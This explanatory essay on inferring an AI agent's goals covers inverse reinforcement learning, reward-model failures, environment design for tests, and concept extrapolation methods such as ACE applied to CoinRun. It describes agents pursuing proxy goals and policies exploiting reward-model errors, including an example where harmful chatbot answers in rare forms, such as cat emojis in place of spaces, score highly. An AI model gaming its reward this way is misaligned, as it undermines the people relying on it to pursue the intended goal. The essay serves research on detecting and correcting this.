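In the third row, the agent's concept differs from the human one. The system aims at its own idea of a healthy patient, and Bellot and colleagues assume that this idea applies to at least 90% of the patients recorded as recovered. The observer needs to know this only for the training environment, because the calculation allows for any relationship between the two concepts elsewhere.

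With this assumption, the lowest possible lead is 0.9 × P_d(*Z* = *z*, *Y* = 1) − 1. That is never above zero, however common level 1 was in training, so the assumption is too weak to rule out a treatment. The system might also count nearly every sick patient as healthy, and the other treatment might then score perfectly under its concept. Ruling out a treatment also requires a limit on how often the system's concept applies to patients who do not recover. If it applies to at most 10% of them, and 90% of training patients have level 1, then treatment 1 leads by at least 0.215. An observer can therefore predict what an agent with a slightly different concept will do, as long as the two concepts agree closely in situations that were common in training and remain common afterwards.

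An agent may fail to notice small differences in utility. The observer can then rule out a decision only if it is worse by some minimum amount, which widens the range. Knowing how the variables influence each other narrows it. For example, if blood pressure varied between patients entirely by chance, the patients at level 1 would be representative of everyone, and treatment 1 would be the better choice after the change. But the observer would have to know that the agent's world model also includes this fact.

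Some beliefs can't be inferred from behavior at all. One example is an agent's belief about whether a decision would have had the same utility for a person from a different group, which is one definition of fairness. Bellot and colleagues prove that the answer "yes" is consistent with any behavior, and that the range of possible answers is equally wide whatever the agent does.

### Training a new agent on an inferred reward

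The frequency bounds and the results of Bellot and colleagues are about predicting an existing agent. People also infer rewards to train new agents on them, which is riskier because the new agent looks for situations where the inferred reward is highest.

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this question for reward learning in general. Developers first train a reward model, a program that estimates the reward, on data such as people's choices between two chatbot answers. They then train a policy to score as highly as possible on the reward model.

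Fluri and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the trained policy earns than the best policy. They divide this by the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the best policy earns 100 points, the worst earns 0 and the trained one earns 70, the regret is 0.3.

Suppose someone demonstrates CoinRun by collecting coins on ordinary levels, and the observer infers that the goal is to reach the right-hand end. The inferred reward has no error on the demonstrations. But an agent trained on it would run past moved coins and get only those in its path. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues tested got about 59% of the coins this way. At that rate, the agent's regret is about 0.4 if the best policy gets every coin and the worst gets none.

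In a forum summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri calls a data distribution safe if low error on it guarantees low regret. More exactly, every reward model whose average error is at most ε, as a share of the reward's range, must lead to a policy whose regret is less than a chosen limit *L*. If every combination of a situation and an action has some chance of appearing in the data, the distribution is safe for a small enough ε. It is sufficient that:

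ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of *J* / range of *R*) × *D*_min × *L*

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, *R* is the true reward for one step, *J* is a policy's total reward, and *D*_min is the probability of the rarest combination in the data. The product of (1 − γ) and (range of *J* / range of *R*) is at most 1. So if there are a million equally frequent combinations, keeping the regret below 0.1 requires an average error of less than about 0.00000007 of the reward's range. Fluri and colleagues show that the formula is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could not relax it much. A chatbot has far more than a million possible combinations of prompt and answer.

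For any fixed ε, some realistic data distributions are not safe. Suppose that ε is 1% and that a bad policy would visit only combinations that make up 0.5% of the data. A reward model could wrongly give those combinations the highest reward and be exactly right about the rest. Its average error would be at most 0.5%, below the limit, but the bad policy would earn the highest reward at every step. Training on this reward model could produce that policy. Training itself would then have caused the shift, and *w* in the frequency bound would be at least 200.

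Fluri illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can take many forms, such as different languages or text with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one form will be very rare in the data, so a reward model can score it highly with almost no effect on its average error. With 100 separate forms, at least one makes up no more than 1% of any data set, so collecting different data cannot remove the problem if the allowed average error, ε, is above 1%.

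Developers often penalize a policy for moving too far from a reference policy. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures can still occur with this penalty.

Like the theorem of Friedl and colleagues about honest agents, these results concern what could happen. A distribution counts as unsafe if even one low-error reward model leads to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is unclear how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause.

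### Rewards in an environment that works differently

An inferred reward can also fail because actions have different effects in the new environment. Skalse and Abate prove that it is not guaranteed to carry over in this case, even if the observer sees the agent's entire policy and uses the right behavior model. This holds for all the standard behavior models and for any change in the effects of actions, even a very small one that affects only one situation.

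The distance between two rewards is how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. Whatever policy the observer sees, there are always two rewards that explain it equally well in the original environment but are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new one.

Their example is an agent on a grid with a slippery floor. If it moves right, it is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. The following two rewards have the property that they describe:

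| Step the agent actually makes | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, choosing right earns an average of 1 under both rewards, (1 + 1 + 1)/3 under reward A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 under reward B. Choosing left earns an average of −1 under both, and up or down earns 0, so the agent behaves the same way with either reward. On a dry floor, where every step is straight, an agent with reward A goes right and an agent with reward B goes left.

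On the slippery floor, the agent can't choose between a straight and a diagonal step, so its choices reveal only the average of their rewards. Rare situations aren't the cause, because every kind of step in the table occurs all the time on that floor.

A tiny change in the floor can matter so much because the theorem allows rewards of any size. Suppose the floor is nearly dry, and a move goes diagonally only 1% of the time. For reward B to match reward A on this floor while still giving −1 for a straight step to the right, it must give 199 for a diagonal one. But few people would take seriously the idea that an agent cares 199 times as much about an accidental diagonal step as about a normal one.

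Restricting the possible rewards makes the problem more manageable. Skalse and Abate point out that their theorems about the effects of actions no longer apply if the reward depends only on the situation and the action, and not on where the agent ends up, but the observer must then be sure that the true reward has this form. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) assume rewards of this form, limited in size, and a somewhat random agent. They prove that a reward inferred in one environment then leads to only a limited loss in similar environments. The limit depends on how well the reward fits the behavior, how different the environments are, and how far apart the allowed rewards can be.

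A change in the discount factor causes the same kind of failure. Suppose an agent can reach an exit either directly or through a side room. We add 90 points to its reward for entering the side room and subtract 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 90, so the two cancel out and the agent's behavior does not change. With a discount factor of 0.8, the loss counts as only 80, so the side room becomes 10 points more attractive. With a larger bonus and penalty, a much smaller change in the discount factor would have the same effect.

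Observing agents with the same reward in several environments can remove much of this ambiguity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which such observations determine the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these conditions are not sufficient when the observer has a limited number of demonstrations. In their counterexample, actions have no effect in one environment and almost none in the other, so the exact opposite of the true reward explains the behavior nearly as well. To avoid this problem, the environments have to differ substantially in what actions do.

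In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) choose the environments one at a time, picking whichever would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than others to infer an equally transferable reward. However, they assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer already knows, so their results don't guarantee the same for an observer whose features leave out the agent's concept.

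The results on transfer assume that an agent works out the best behavior for its new environment. This assumption suits a new agent that trains there on the inferred reward. It is less suited to predicting an existing agent whose network no longer changes, like the one in CoinRun, because its fixed weights determine how it responds to unfamiliar images. Even an observer who had inferred exactly the right reward for training could not be sure that the agent would act on it in the new environment.

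## Would tests in new environments reveal the agent's concept?

An observer who has watched an agent in only one environment can't tell apart goals that lead to the same behavior there. Watching the agent in other environments can help distinguish them, and new levels are easy to make for game-playing agents. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that, under ideal conditions, a small number of environments is enough to determine an agent's reward almost completely.

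### How each environment shrinks the set of possible rewards

Amin and Singh describe an environment by a list of *d* states and the effects of each action. The reward is one number per state. The agent always acts optimally, and the observer sees what it would do in every state. For an environment *E* and observed behavior π, the consistent set K(*E*, π) contains every reward, within fixed limits, that would make π optimal in *E*. The true reward must lie in the consistent set of every environment the observer has tried, so after *n* of them the remaining candidates are:

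K(*E*₁, π₁) ∩ K(*E*₂, π₂) ∩ … ∩ K(*E*_n, π_n)

Each new environment either removes candidates or leaves the set unchanged.

In one of their examples, an agent in a maze takes the shortest path to a square *x* from wherever it starts. Only *x* may be rewarding, or another square, *y*, may give a smaller reward that the agent collects whenever a shortest path to *x* runs through it. Both possibilities fit its behavior in this maze. Moving the walls shows that *y* is rewarding too. A further maze shows that the agent prefers *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* at least 11, which lets the observer compare how much each square is worth.

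No environment can remove representational unidentifiability, such as the ambiguity between a reward and twice that reward. Amin and Singh treat it as harmless and eliminate it by rescaling each reward so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They also set aside agents that value all states equally, because any behavior would be optimal for them. New environments can, however, remove experimental unidentifiability.

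### How few environments can be enough

If the observer can build any environment on the given states, the number of environments needed to find every state's reward to within ε grows only with log(*d*/ε). The method first looks for the best state. It pairs up the states and lets the agent choose whether to stay in its state or move to the other one in the pair. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each round needs only one environment and halves the number of candidates. The same procedure finds the worst state.

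In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and otherwise to the worst. If it stays when the gamble has a 50% chance of success but takes it at 75%, it values the state at between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further environment halves this range for all the states at once. With 1,024 states and a precision of 0.01, the observer needs 10 environments to find the best state, 10 for the worst and 7 for the gambles, or 27 in total. With a million states, about 47 are enough.

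Amin and Singh consider such freedom unrealistic, so they also studied an observer who can only add or remove walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. With a single maze, their best attempt had an error above 5. After 25 randomly built mazes, the error was still 0.97, about the same as overlooking one of the 1-point squares. When the observer instead picked each maze to shrink the consistent set as much as possible, the error after 25 mazes was 0.27.

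Two environments can be enough to recover an agent's reward if they differ in the right way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an exact test for somewhat random agents that share one reward. The two environments define a system of linear equations with 2|*S*| unknowns, the long-run values of each of the |*S*| states in each environment. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when 2|*S*| − 1 of the equations are independent. A 100-state grid passed the test when moves went astray 20% of the time in one version and 40% in the other. A single grid also passed with two agents that discounted the future differently.

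The same paper proves that no number of environments is enough if some part of the situation, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the agent does. An agent that cannot influence the wind might like northerly winds, but this preference would never affect its choices. The inferred reward can still predict behavior. In a grid with wind, it stopped improving after observations from four agents, each with a different wind pattern, yet it was good enough to produce optimal behavior under a new pattern. Not knowing the agent's preferences about the wind would matter only if an agent gained control over it.

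Limiting the possible rewards in advance also helps. In a model of a firm's investments with 400 states, two environments gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to determine the reward. When the researchers assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the same two environments determined it exactly.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, show that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, because its layout limits which features an agent can trade against each other. The feedback includes demonstrations, comparisons between two paths and corrections. In one pair of grids, an observer could learn everything from the first that the second could teach, and more. Larian and colleagues then generated 50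 grids, held some back for testing, and chose among the rest based on the constraints each would add on the reward. Demonstrations from about five grids brought the loss on the held-back grids to zero or nearly zero. The same amount of feedback spread at random over the grids left a clear loss.

### Three levels for eight features

Suppose that in training the agent's destination always had the same eight features: a coin, a wall, a flag, a torch, a crate, a blue tile, a ledge and a position at the right edge. The agent follows exactly one of these features without error, but the observer does not know which one. After any number of training levels, all eight remain possible.

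The tester now builds levels with two places, A and B, and divides the features between them. The agent goes to whichever place has the feature it follows.

| Feature the agent follows | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | A | A | A |
| Wall | A | A | B |
| Right edge | A | B | A |
| Flag | A | B | B |
| Torch | B | A | A |
| Crate | B | A | B |
| Blue tile | B | B | A |
| Ledge | B | B | B |

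Each feature has its own pattern of answers, so three levels are enough to identify which feature the agent follows. If the agent goes to A, then B, then B, it follows the flag. Two levels would be too few, because they allow only four patterns. Ten levels can distinguish 1,000 features.

If the agent sometimes makes mistakes, the tester needs only a few more runs. For example, if the agent goes to the wrong place 5% of the time, the tester can run each level three times and take the majority result. The majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time, so nine runs across three levels identify the feature with about 98% reliability.

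### Agents that combine features

The three levels work only if the agent follows a single feature, as the tester assumed. Suppose it instead goes to the place that has at least two of the coin, the flag and the crate. The coin and the flag are at A in level 1, the coin and the crate are at A in level 2, and the flag and the crate are at B in level 3. The agent therefore goes to A, A and B, just as it would if it followed the wall. The tester concludes that the agent follows the wall, which plays no part in its rule.

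If we assume nothing about how the agent combines features, each combination that training didn't cover needs its own test. Three features left 64 rules that fit the training data. Eight features have 256 combinations, of which training covers two, so about 3 × 10⁷⁶ rules fit and a tester would have to present the other 254 combinations. With 20 features, the number of tests exceeds a million.

Intermediate assumptions require an intermediate number of tests. If the tester assumes that the agent requires one or more of the eight features and ignores the rest, there are 255 possible rules. The tester can build eight levels, each containing a place that lacks exactly one feature, with a different feature missing in each level. The agent refuses to go there if it requires the missing feature and goes if it doesn't, so eight levels are enough to identify the rule. No method can guarantee identifying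 it with fewer yes-or-no answers. The number of tests therefore depends mostly on what the tester assumes about the form of the agent's rule.

### Distinctions missing from the tester's list

Amin and Singh's theorem determines the reward only for the states on a given list. Suppose the list has one entry for each square of a maze, and the agent wants cheese. If the cheese is in different squares in different mazes, the same square will seem valuable in one maze and worthless in another. The set of rewards consistent with the agent's behavior may then shrink until it contains only rewards that value all squares equally, which fit any behavior. This would be a sign that the list leaves something out or that the agent does not act optimally.

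If the tester changes only the walls and always leaves the cheese in the same square, the consistent set shrinks around a reward for that square. The tester gets no warning that this inference will fail the first time someone moves the cheese. Two concepts agree on all of these test mazes, which is the same defect the agent's training levels had.

Testers vary only the features they think of, and even a sensible variation can mislead them. The test with the yellow gem and the red line was misleading because the tester's categories, color and shape, did not match the color grids that the network received.

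A trained network with fixed weights may also respond arbitrarily to an unfamiliar gamble between two states, and the observer would interpret that response as a preference.

Some informative situations are hard to set up. To find out whether a system reports whether code is correct or only what an engineer would say about it, a tester needs code that the tester knows is faulty but the engineer would approve. Testers can plant faults, which help to the extent that they resemble the ones nobody has found.

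### Choosing the next test

A test is useful when the remaining hypotheses predict different results. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures usefulness by expected information gain, the average amount by which a result would reduce the observer's uncertainty. It uses this to choose where a person's next demonstration should start in a grid where the learner does not know how good or bad mud, water and lava are.

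When each hypothesis predicts one result with certainty, the gain is easy to calculate:

gain = − Σ_r P(*r*) log₂ P(*r*)

P(*r*) is the total probability of the hypotheses that predict result *r*. If eight features are equally likely, an ordinary training level provides no information, since all eight predict the same result. A level that separates the coin from the other seven provides 0.54 bits, and one that splits the features four against four provides a full bit. But if the tester starts 50% sure that the agent follows the coin, separating the coin from everything else also provides a full bit. The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun were in roughly this position. Once they had ruled out the coin, the best next test was one that divided the remaining candidates, such as the wall that the character could walk through.

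The number of tests needed also depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. A CoinRun agent that only runs to the end hits a randomly placed coin about 59% of the time. If a coin-seeker would get it 95% of the time, the observer needs about eight such levels on average to reach odds of 99 to 1 that the agent is not seeking coins. If the coin is on a ledge where a passing agent touches it only 5% of the time, about two levels are enough.

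Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the environment in which the best plan under current beliefs would lose the most reward, averaged over the surviving hypotheses. This avoids testing states that no sensible agent would visit. In their maze experiment, an expert heads for the nearest of three goal squares and avoids lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always went to the same goal, so the observer never learned about the other two. Some randomly built mazes had no route to any goal and revealed nothing. After two demonstrations in each of three mazes chosen by the method, the observer had located all three goals and the lava.

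Carefully chosen environments did not always give better results than random ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues also inferred rewards for simulated robots and tested them under changed gravity and body shapes, on a scale where random behavior scores 0 and the expert scores 100. For a two-legged running robot, rewards from random environments scored 40, against 35 for carefully chosen environments and 16 for a single one, so variety mattered more than the method of choosing. In a maze with continuous movement, rewards from carefully chosen environments scored 71, against 53 for random ones and 52 for a single one, so the improvement came from choosing carefully.

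Choosing hard test levels is a poor substitute for choosing levels where the possible concepts would lead to different behavior. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects levels that are solvable but hard for several different policies, so that testers can use one collection for many agents. Such levels are good at exposing weak skills, but an agent that fails one may simply lack the skill, and a level that separates two goals can be very easy.

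One easy and sensitive test is to give an agent two equally good routes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used a grid with two shortest paths, one of which passed a key that opened nothing. An agent that values keys only for opening doors has no reason to prefer either path, but one with even a slight attraction to keys may choose the path with the key. The agent solved its tasks reliably, including those where it needed a key to open a door, but useless keys still systematically influenced its behavior.

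### Searching for separating levels automatically

The tests described so far require a person to think of the candidate goals. The adversary in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* doesn't need them, because it searches for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. The paper uses this search during training to correct the agent, but it could also find failures in a finished agent.

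The experiments used three games: one with cheese normally in the corner of a maze, one with cheese normally on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the proxy. Ordinary training produced agents that pursued the proxy until this share reached about 10% in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. The adversary found the rare separating levels and repeated them. Its strongest version, which could also edit levels and had access to the best possible score for each, prevented the failure at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

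When no training levels separated the cheese from the corner, an adversary that could only repeat levels could not expose the difference. One that could edit levels succeeded only if its edits could separate the two. Someone still has to build a generator that can produce the missing situations. The adversary must also be able to detect when the agent does badly. In the key game, one version estimated the best possible score from the agent's own past results. Because the agent rarely did well by chance on levels with few chests, this estimate could be too low and understate how far the agent fell short. Agents trained with this version did worse than those given ordinary training.

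The researchers also tested trained agents on 122 levels that were identical except for the position of the cheese. The results map where in the maze an agent still collects the cheese and where it does not. Readers can learn more about the proxy from this map than from an average score, because they can compare the failures with the route to the corner.

Brown and Young avoided the problem of selection by testing every pair of their 24 objects, which took 27,600 episodes per agent. This was feasible because the objects differed only in color and shape, with four colors and six shapes. If an agent's choice also depended on where in the maze an object lay, this would have looked like randomness in the results.

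### What a passed test shows

Checking whether an agent has one particular goal takes fewer tests than finding out which goal it has. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) prove that two environments are enough to verify that an agent's reward is close to a known human reward, however many states there are. Suppose that people value some state at 0.6, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. In one environment, the agent can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 55% chance of the best state and a 45% chance of the worst, and it should stay. In the other, the chance of the best state is 65%, and it should gamble. The two environments include such a choice for every state between the best and the worst. An agent that makes all the right choices values every state within 0.05 of the human value.

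With a discount factor of 0.9, total reward can be as high as 10, and such an agent would lose at most 1 point in any environment with the same states. The guarantee covers untested environments, but it depends on the agent being rational, having some preferences, and distinguishing only the states on the tester's list.

Brown and colleagues prove that, if the agent is not assumed to be rational, no finite number of observed actions can establish exact agreement. An agent that acts at random might pick the right action every time during the test. If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent trials on randomly drawn situations, the result then supports only a limit on its error rate, of about 3/*n*, and only for situations drawn in the same way.

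A passed test counts against the hypotheses that predicted a failure but doesn't distinguish between those that predicted a pass. Suppose an agent goes to the coin's place in all three of the levels above, so that a tester who considers eight single features is certain it follows the coin. An agent that goes wherever it finds at least two of the coin, the wall and the right edge would also pass all three, but it would ignore a coin lying in the open. A level with the coin alone at A and the other seven features at B would distinguish the two agents, although for a tester who considers only the eight single features, this is the least informative way to divide them.

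## Can the missing concept be added to the observer's hypotheses?

A tester whose list of hypotheses contains only single features can pass an agent that follows a combination of them, and Ruth can watch any number of ordinary levels without considering the right-hand end. Both need hypotheses they haven't thought of. Researchers have tried to find such hypotheses by modeling how an agent sees its task, by generating rival concepts from data, and by looking inside the network.

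### Inferring what an agent notices

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that happens to be unlocked. Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the building will infer that she prefers the restaurant.

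Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a task a construal, a term from Mark Ho and colleagues' research on how people plan. People leave out details to save effort. Standard IRL ignores this and assumes that the person plans with the true transition function *T*, the rule that gives the effects of each action. Rane and colleagues infer the reward *R* together with *T̃*, the transition function that the person has in mind:

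P(*R*, *T̃* | ζ) = P(ζ | *R*, *T̃*) × P(*R*, *T̃*) / P(ζ)

Here ζ is the observed path. This is Bayes' rule as used for goals alone, except that the likelihood now assumes actions have the effects *T̃* describes. Summing over all construals gives the probability of each reward.

Rane and colleagues tested this in three mazes, each with a pink goal, a yellow goal and 3-by-3 blocks of squares. Dark blue squares stop a walker, but some blocks have a light blue notch that a walker can pass through. Each simulated walker preferred either the pink or the yellow goal, and either used the notches or treated every block as solid.

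The hardest walker to interpret prefers pink and overlooks the notches. In one maze, it can reach the pink goal without going through a notch, and it does. In the other two, pink is accessible only through a notch, so the walker goes to yellow instead. A model that inferred only the reward wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the walker preferred yellow. The model that also inferred the construal correctly identified the preference for pink. For walkers who used the notches, the two models did about equally well.

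A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that a walker goes to its favorite among the goals it thinks it can reach 95% of the time. (The number is invented.)

| Hypothesis | Open maze: goes to pink | First closed maze: goes to yellow | Second closed maze: goes to yellow | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pink, notices notches | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Prefers yellow, notices notches | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
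| Prefers pink, overlooks notches | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.857 |
| Prefers yellow, overlooks notches | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 |

An observer who considers only the first two rows, with equal prior probabilities, is 95% sure that the walker prefers yellow. An observer who considers all four is about 90% sure that it prefers pink.

The longer list would not have been enough without the open maze. Three of the four hypotheses predict the same behavior in closed mazes, so an observer with all four would give yellow a probability of 67%, and watching more closed mazes would not raise it. Like Karl, this observer would stay unsure until it saw a different kind of maze.

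Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much an observer can lose by ignoring construals. They compare the policy that a learner would derive with the construal to the one it would derive without it, and measure how much reward the two earn on the true task:

gap ≤ γ × *R*_max / (1 − γ)² × max ‖*T* − *T̃*‖₁

*R*_max is the largest reward in absolute size, and γ is the discount factor. The last term is the greatest difference between an action's true effects and the effects the person assumes. It ranges from 0, if the two are the same, to 2, if they share no outcomes.

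With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, a difference of 0.1 allows a gap of up to 9 in total reward. Total reward lies between −10 and 10, so no two policies can be more than 20 apart. For a walker who mistakes a notch for a wall, the difference is 2 and the bound is 180, which rules out nothing. The bound is therefore useful only when the person's picture is nearly right. The evidence that large errors happen comes from the mazes.

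### What people infer about walkers

Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker realized that it could walk through notches and whether it preferred pink to yellow. For three of the four kinds of walker, 98% or 99% of participants got the preference right. For the kind that preferred pink and overlooked the notches, 70% did, and the other 30% made the same mistake as the model that inferred only the reward.

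People's answers about preferences correlated more strongly with the joint model (0.97) than with the reward-only model (0.76), but each correlation is based on only four kinds of walker. More importantly, participants had the missing hypothesis before they saw any paths, because they had read in the instructions that people might not be paying attention to the notches and that some goals might therefore seem inaccessible to them. The study shows that most people can use such a hypothesis, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

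### When a person observes a machine

In this work a machine observes a person, whereas with CoinRun a person observes an agent, but the formula applies to both. A human observer can pair every candidate goal with every candidate belief about the level's layout, which produces hypotheses such as "wants the coin and expects it at the right-hand end". The warning also applies to both, because an observer who assumes that the agent detects everything on the screen will mistake its blind spots for preferences. This happened with the agents that seemed to prefer yellow gems and often could not see the red lines.

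Listing the candidate construals is difficult. Alice's picture of the city is the observer's own picture with one detail missing, so an observer can generate possible construals by deleting details. Rane and colleagues needed only one deletion because they had built the mazes and knew that the notches mattered. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features, and that a hard-coded model like theirs would clearly be insufficient there. If a person might overlook any combination of 20 details, there are more than a million possible construals.

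A trained network's representation need not be a simplified version of a human one. An agent that relies on the green part of an image uses neither the human concept of "color" nor that of "shape", and deleting details from a human description would not produce its concept. The theory of construals also predicts which simplifications a person is likely to make, those that save effort with little loss, but it is a theory of human attention and gives little guidance about networks. An observer who is unsure what Alice noticed can also ask her.

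### When a concept comes apart

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, starts from the label people gave the training data and looks for everything it could mean. He uses the term "model splintering" for cases where the features or concepts behind a goal break down because the world, or someone's understanding of it, has changed. He calls extending the old concept to the new situation "concept extrapolation".

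An old concept can have one obvious successor or several. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives the example of temperature. The everyday idea behind "it feels hot today" has at least two successors: the quantity that physicists define through energy and entropy, and the sensation of heat that neuroscientists study. The two can differ, and someone whose goal was to "keep the temperature comfortable" would have to choose between them.

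A program that appeared to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to detect chest drains, the thin tubes that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The two concepts agree on patients who are already being treated but not on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. A program that had formed both concepts could have prompted its developers to choose between them.

### Training a network to hold rival concepts

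*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method that does roughly this. Its example is a classifier trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. The classifier can fit these pictures perfectly using either the animal or the background, and ordinary training settles on one without any sign that the other would also work.

Their network has a shared part that processes the picture and two or more outputs, called heads, that each classify it. In the first stage, every head learns to classify the labeled pictures correctly, while training also pushes the heads to give different answers on unlabeled pictures from the new situation, such as cows in a desert.

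Lee and colleagues train the heads so that their answers on the new pictures are close to statistically independent, which means that knowing one head's answer gives almost no information about the other's. Rewarding the heads for disagreeing as much as possible would not be enough, because two heads that always gave opposite answers on the new pictures would be using the same feature. A further term in the training objective discourages a head from giving the same answer to every new picture.

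In the second stage, the method finds the new pictures on which the heads differ most, a person labels a few of them, and the method keeps the most accurate head. One label was sometimes enough. A person can instead look at heat maps of the regions each head relies on and choose the head that relies on the animal.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds. In the training set, waterbirds always appeared in front of water and landbirds in front of land. The test set included all four combinations of bird and background, and the score was the accuracy on the worst one. Two networks trained independently reached 34.8%. Using labels to choose the better of the two gave only 36.0%, because both had learned much the same thing. The network with diverse heads reached 82.4%. On tasks of this kind, the method did better with four labels from the new situation than two other methods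 did with 128.

This addresses the observer's problem more directly than inference over construals, because no one has to think of the background as a possible concept. Someone only has to collect pictures in which the animal and its usual background don't always appear together, and they don't have to notice this.

### How the new data shape the candidates

The candidate concepts depend on which unlabeled images are used. Armstrong describes a task in which each image shows two zeros, one above the other, or two ones. People see two features that could explain the labels, the top digit and the bottom digit. A network could use hundreds, since any single curve of a zero is enough to tell it from a one. Unlabeled images that show a zero above a one distinguish "top digit" from "bottom digit". Images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another distinguish different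 concepts. *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, a forum post about this approach, says that such data also help people interpret the hypotheses they already had.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured how strongly the results depend on the unlabeled data. They compared Diversify and Disambiguate with D-BAT, a similar method that, unlike Diversify and Disambiguate, pushes its hypotheses to disagree on all the new data. Each method worked best when the data matched its objective's assumptions. Diversify and Disambiguate did best when the true concept and the misleading one agreed on half of the new examples, and D-BAT when they agreed on none. At other levels of agreement, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points.

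The choice of network mattered almost as much. On standard tests, the second-best combination of network design and earlier training scored up to 20 points lower than the best. No combination was best on both data sets Benoit and colleagues used for this comparison.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, loosen the assumption about the new data. Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) requires its heads to disagree only on a limited share of the new examples, and it picks the ones on which they already disagree most. The user sets a minimum for this share. With the minimum at 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the concepts differed on 10% of the new data, though its accuracy fell as they differed more often. With the minimum at 50%, it did best when they differed on half or more and poorly when they differed on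 less. So someone still has to estimate how often two concepts will disagree when at least one of them is unknown. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the share from how well the heads fit held-back data, which requires no labels from the new situation.

### The corrected CoinRun agent

Armstrong and colleagues had used an earlier version of ACE on CoinRun. Their agent first trained on ordinary levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It mostly moved right, and it stored the images from the first 50 time steps. The algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two hypotheses about the reward. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin.

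The algorithm can then show a person one typical high-scoring image for each hypothesis, and the person picks the one with the coin. Armstrong and colleagues describe this choice as a single bit of information. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, rewarded only by the chosen hypothesis. Armstrong and colleagues also trained a "prudent" agent, which pursued the average of the two hypotheses without any human choice. All the agents then played 50,000 new levels with moved coins.

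| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent agent, no human choice | 65.42% |
| Agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The corrected agent, which has the human choice, got the coin about 12.6 percentage points more often than the standard one. In one level, the standard agent ends up jumping against the right-hand wall, while the corrected agent turns back for the coin. In another, the standard agent stays short of the monsters, while the corrected one jumps straight to a coin among them. These levels are better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages, which include coins hit by accident.

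The corrected agent still misses 28% of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues don't say how often it dies on the way and how often it finishes at the wall, so we can't tell whether it fails because it lacks skill or because it pursues the wrong goal. The prudent agent may gain less because of a rule specific to this game. Taking the coin ends the level, which stops the agent from reaching the right-hand end, so its two goals partly conflict. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong calls such cautious mixtures a placeholder for a fuller method and says that they don't really work when the candidate goals are direct opposites.

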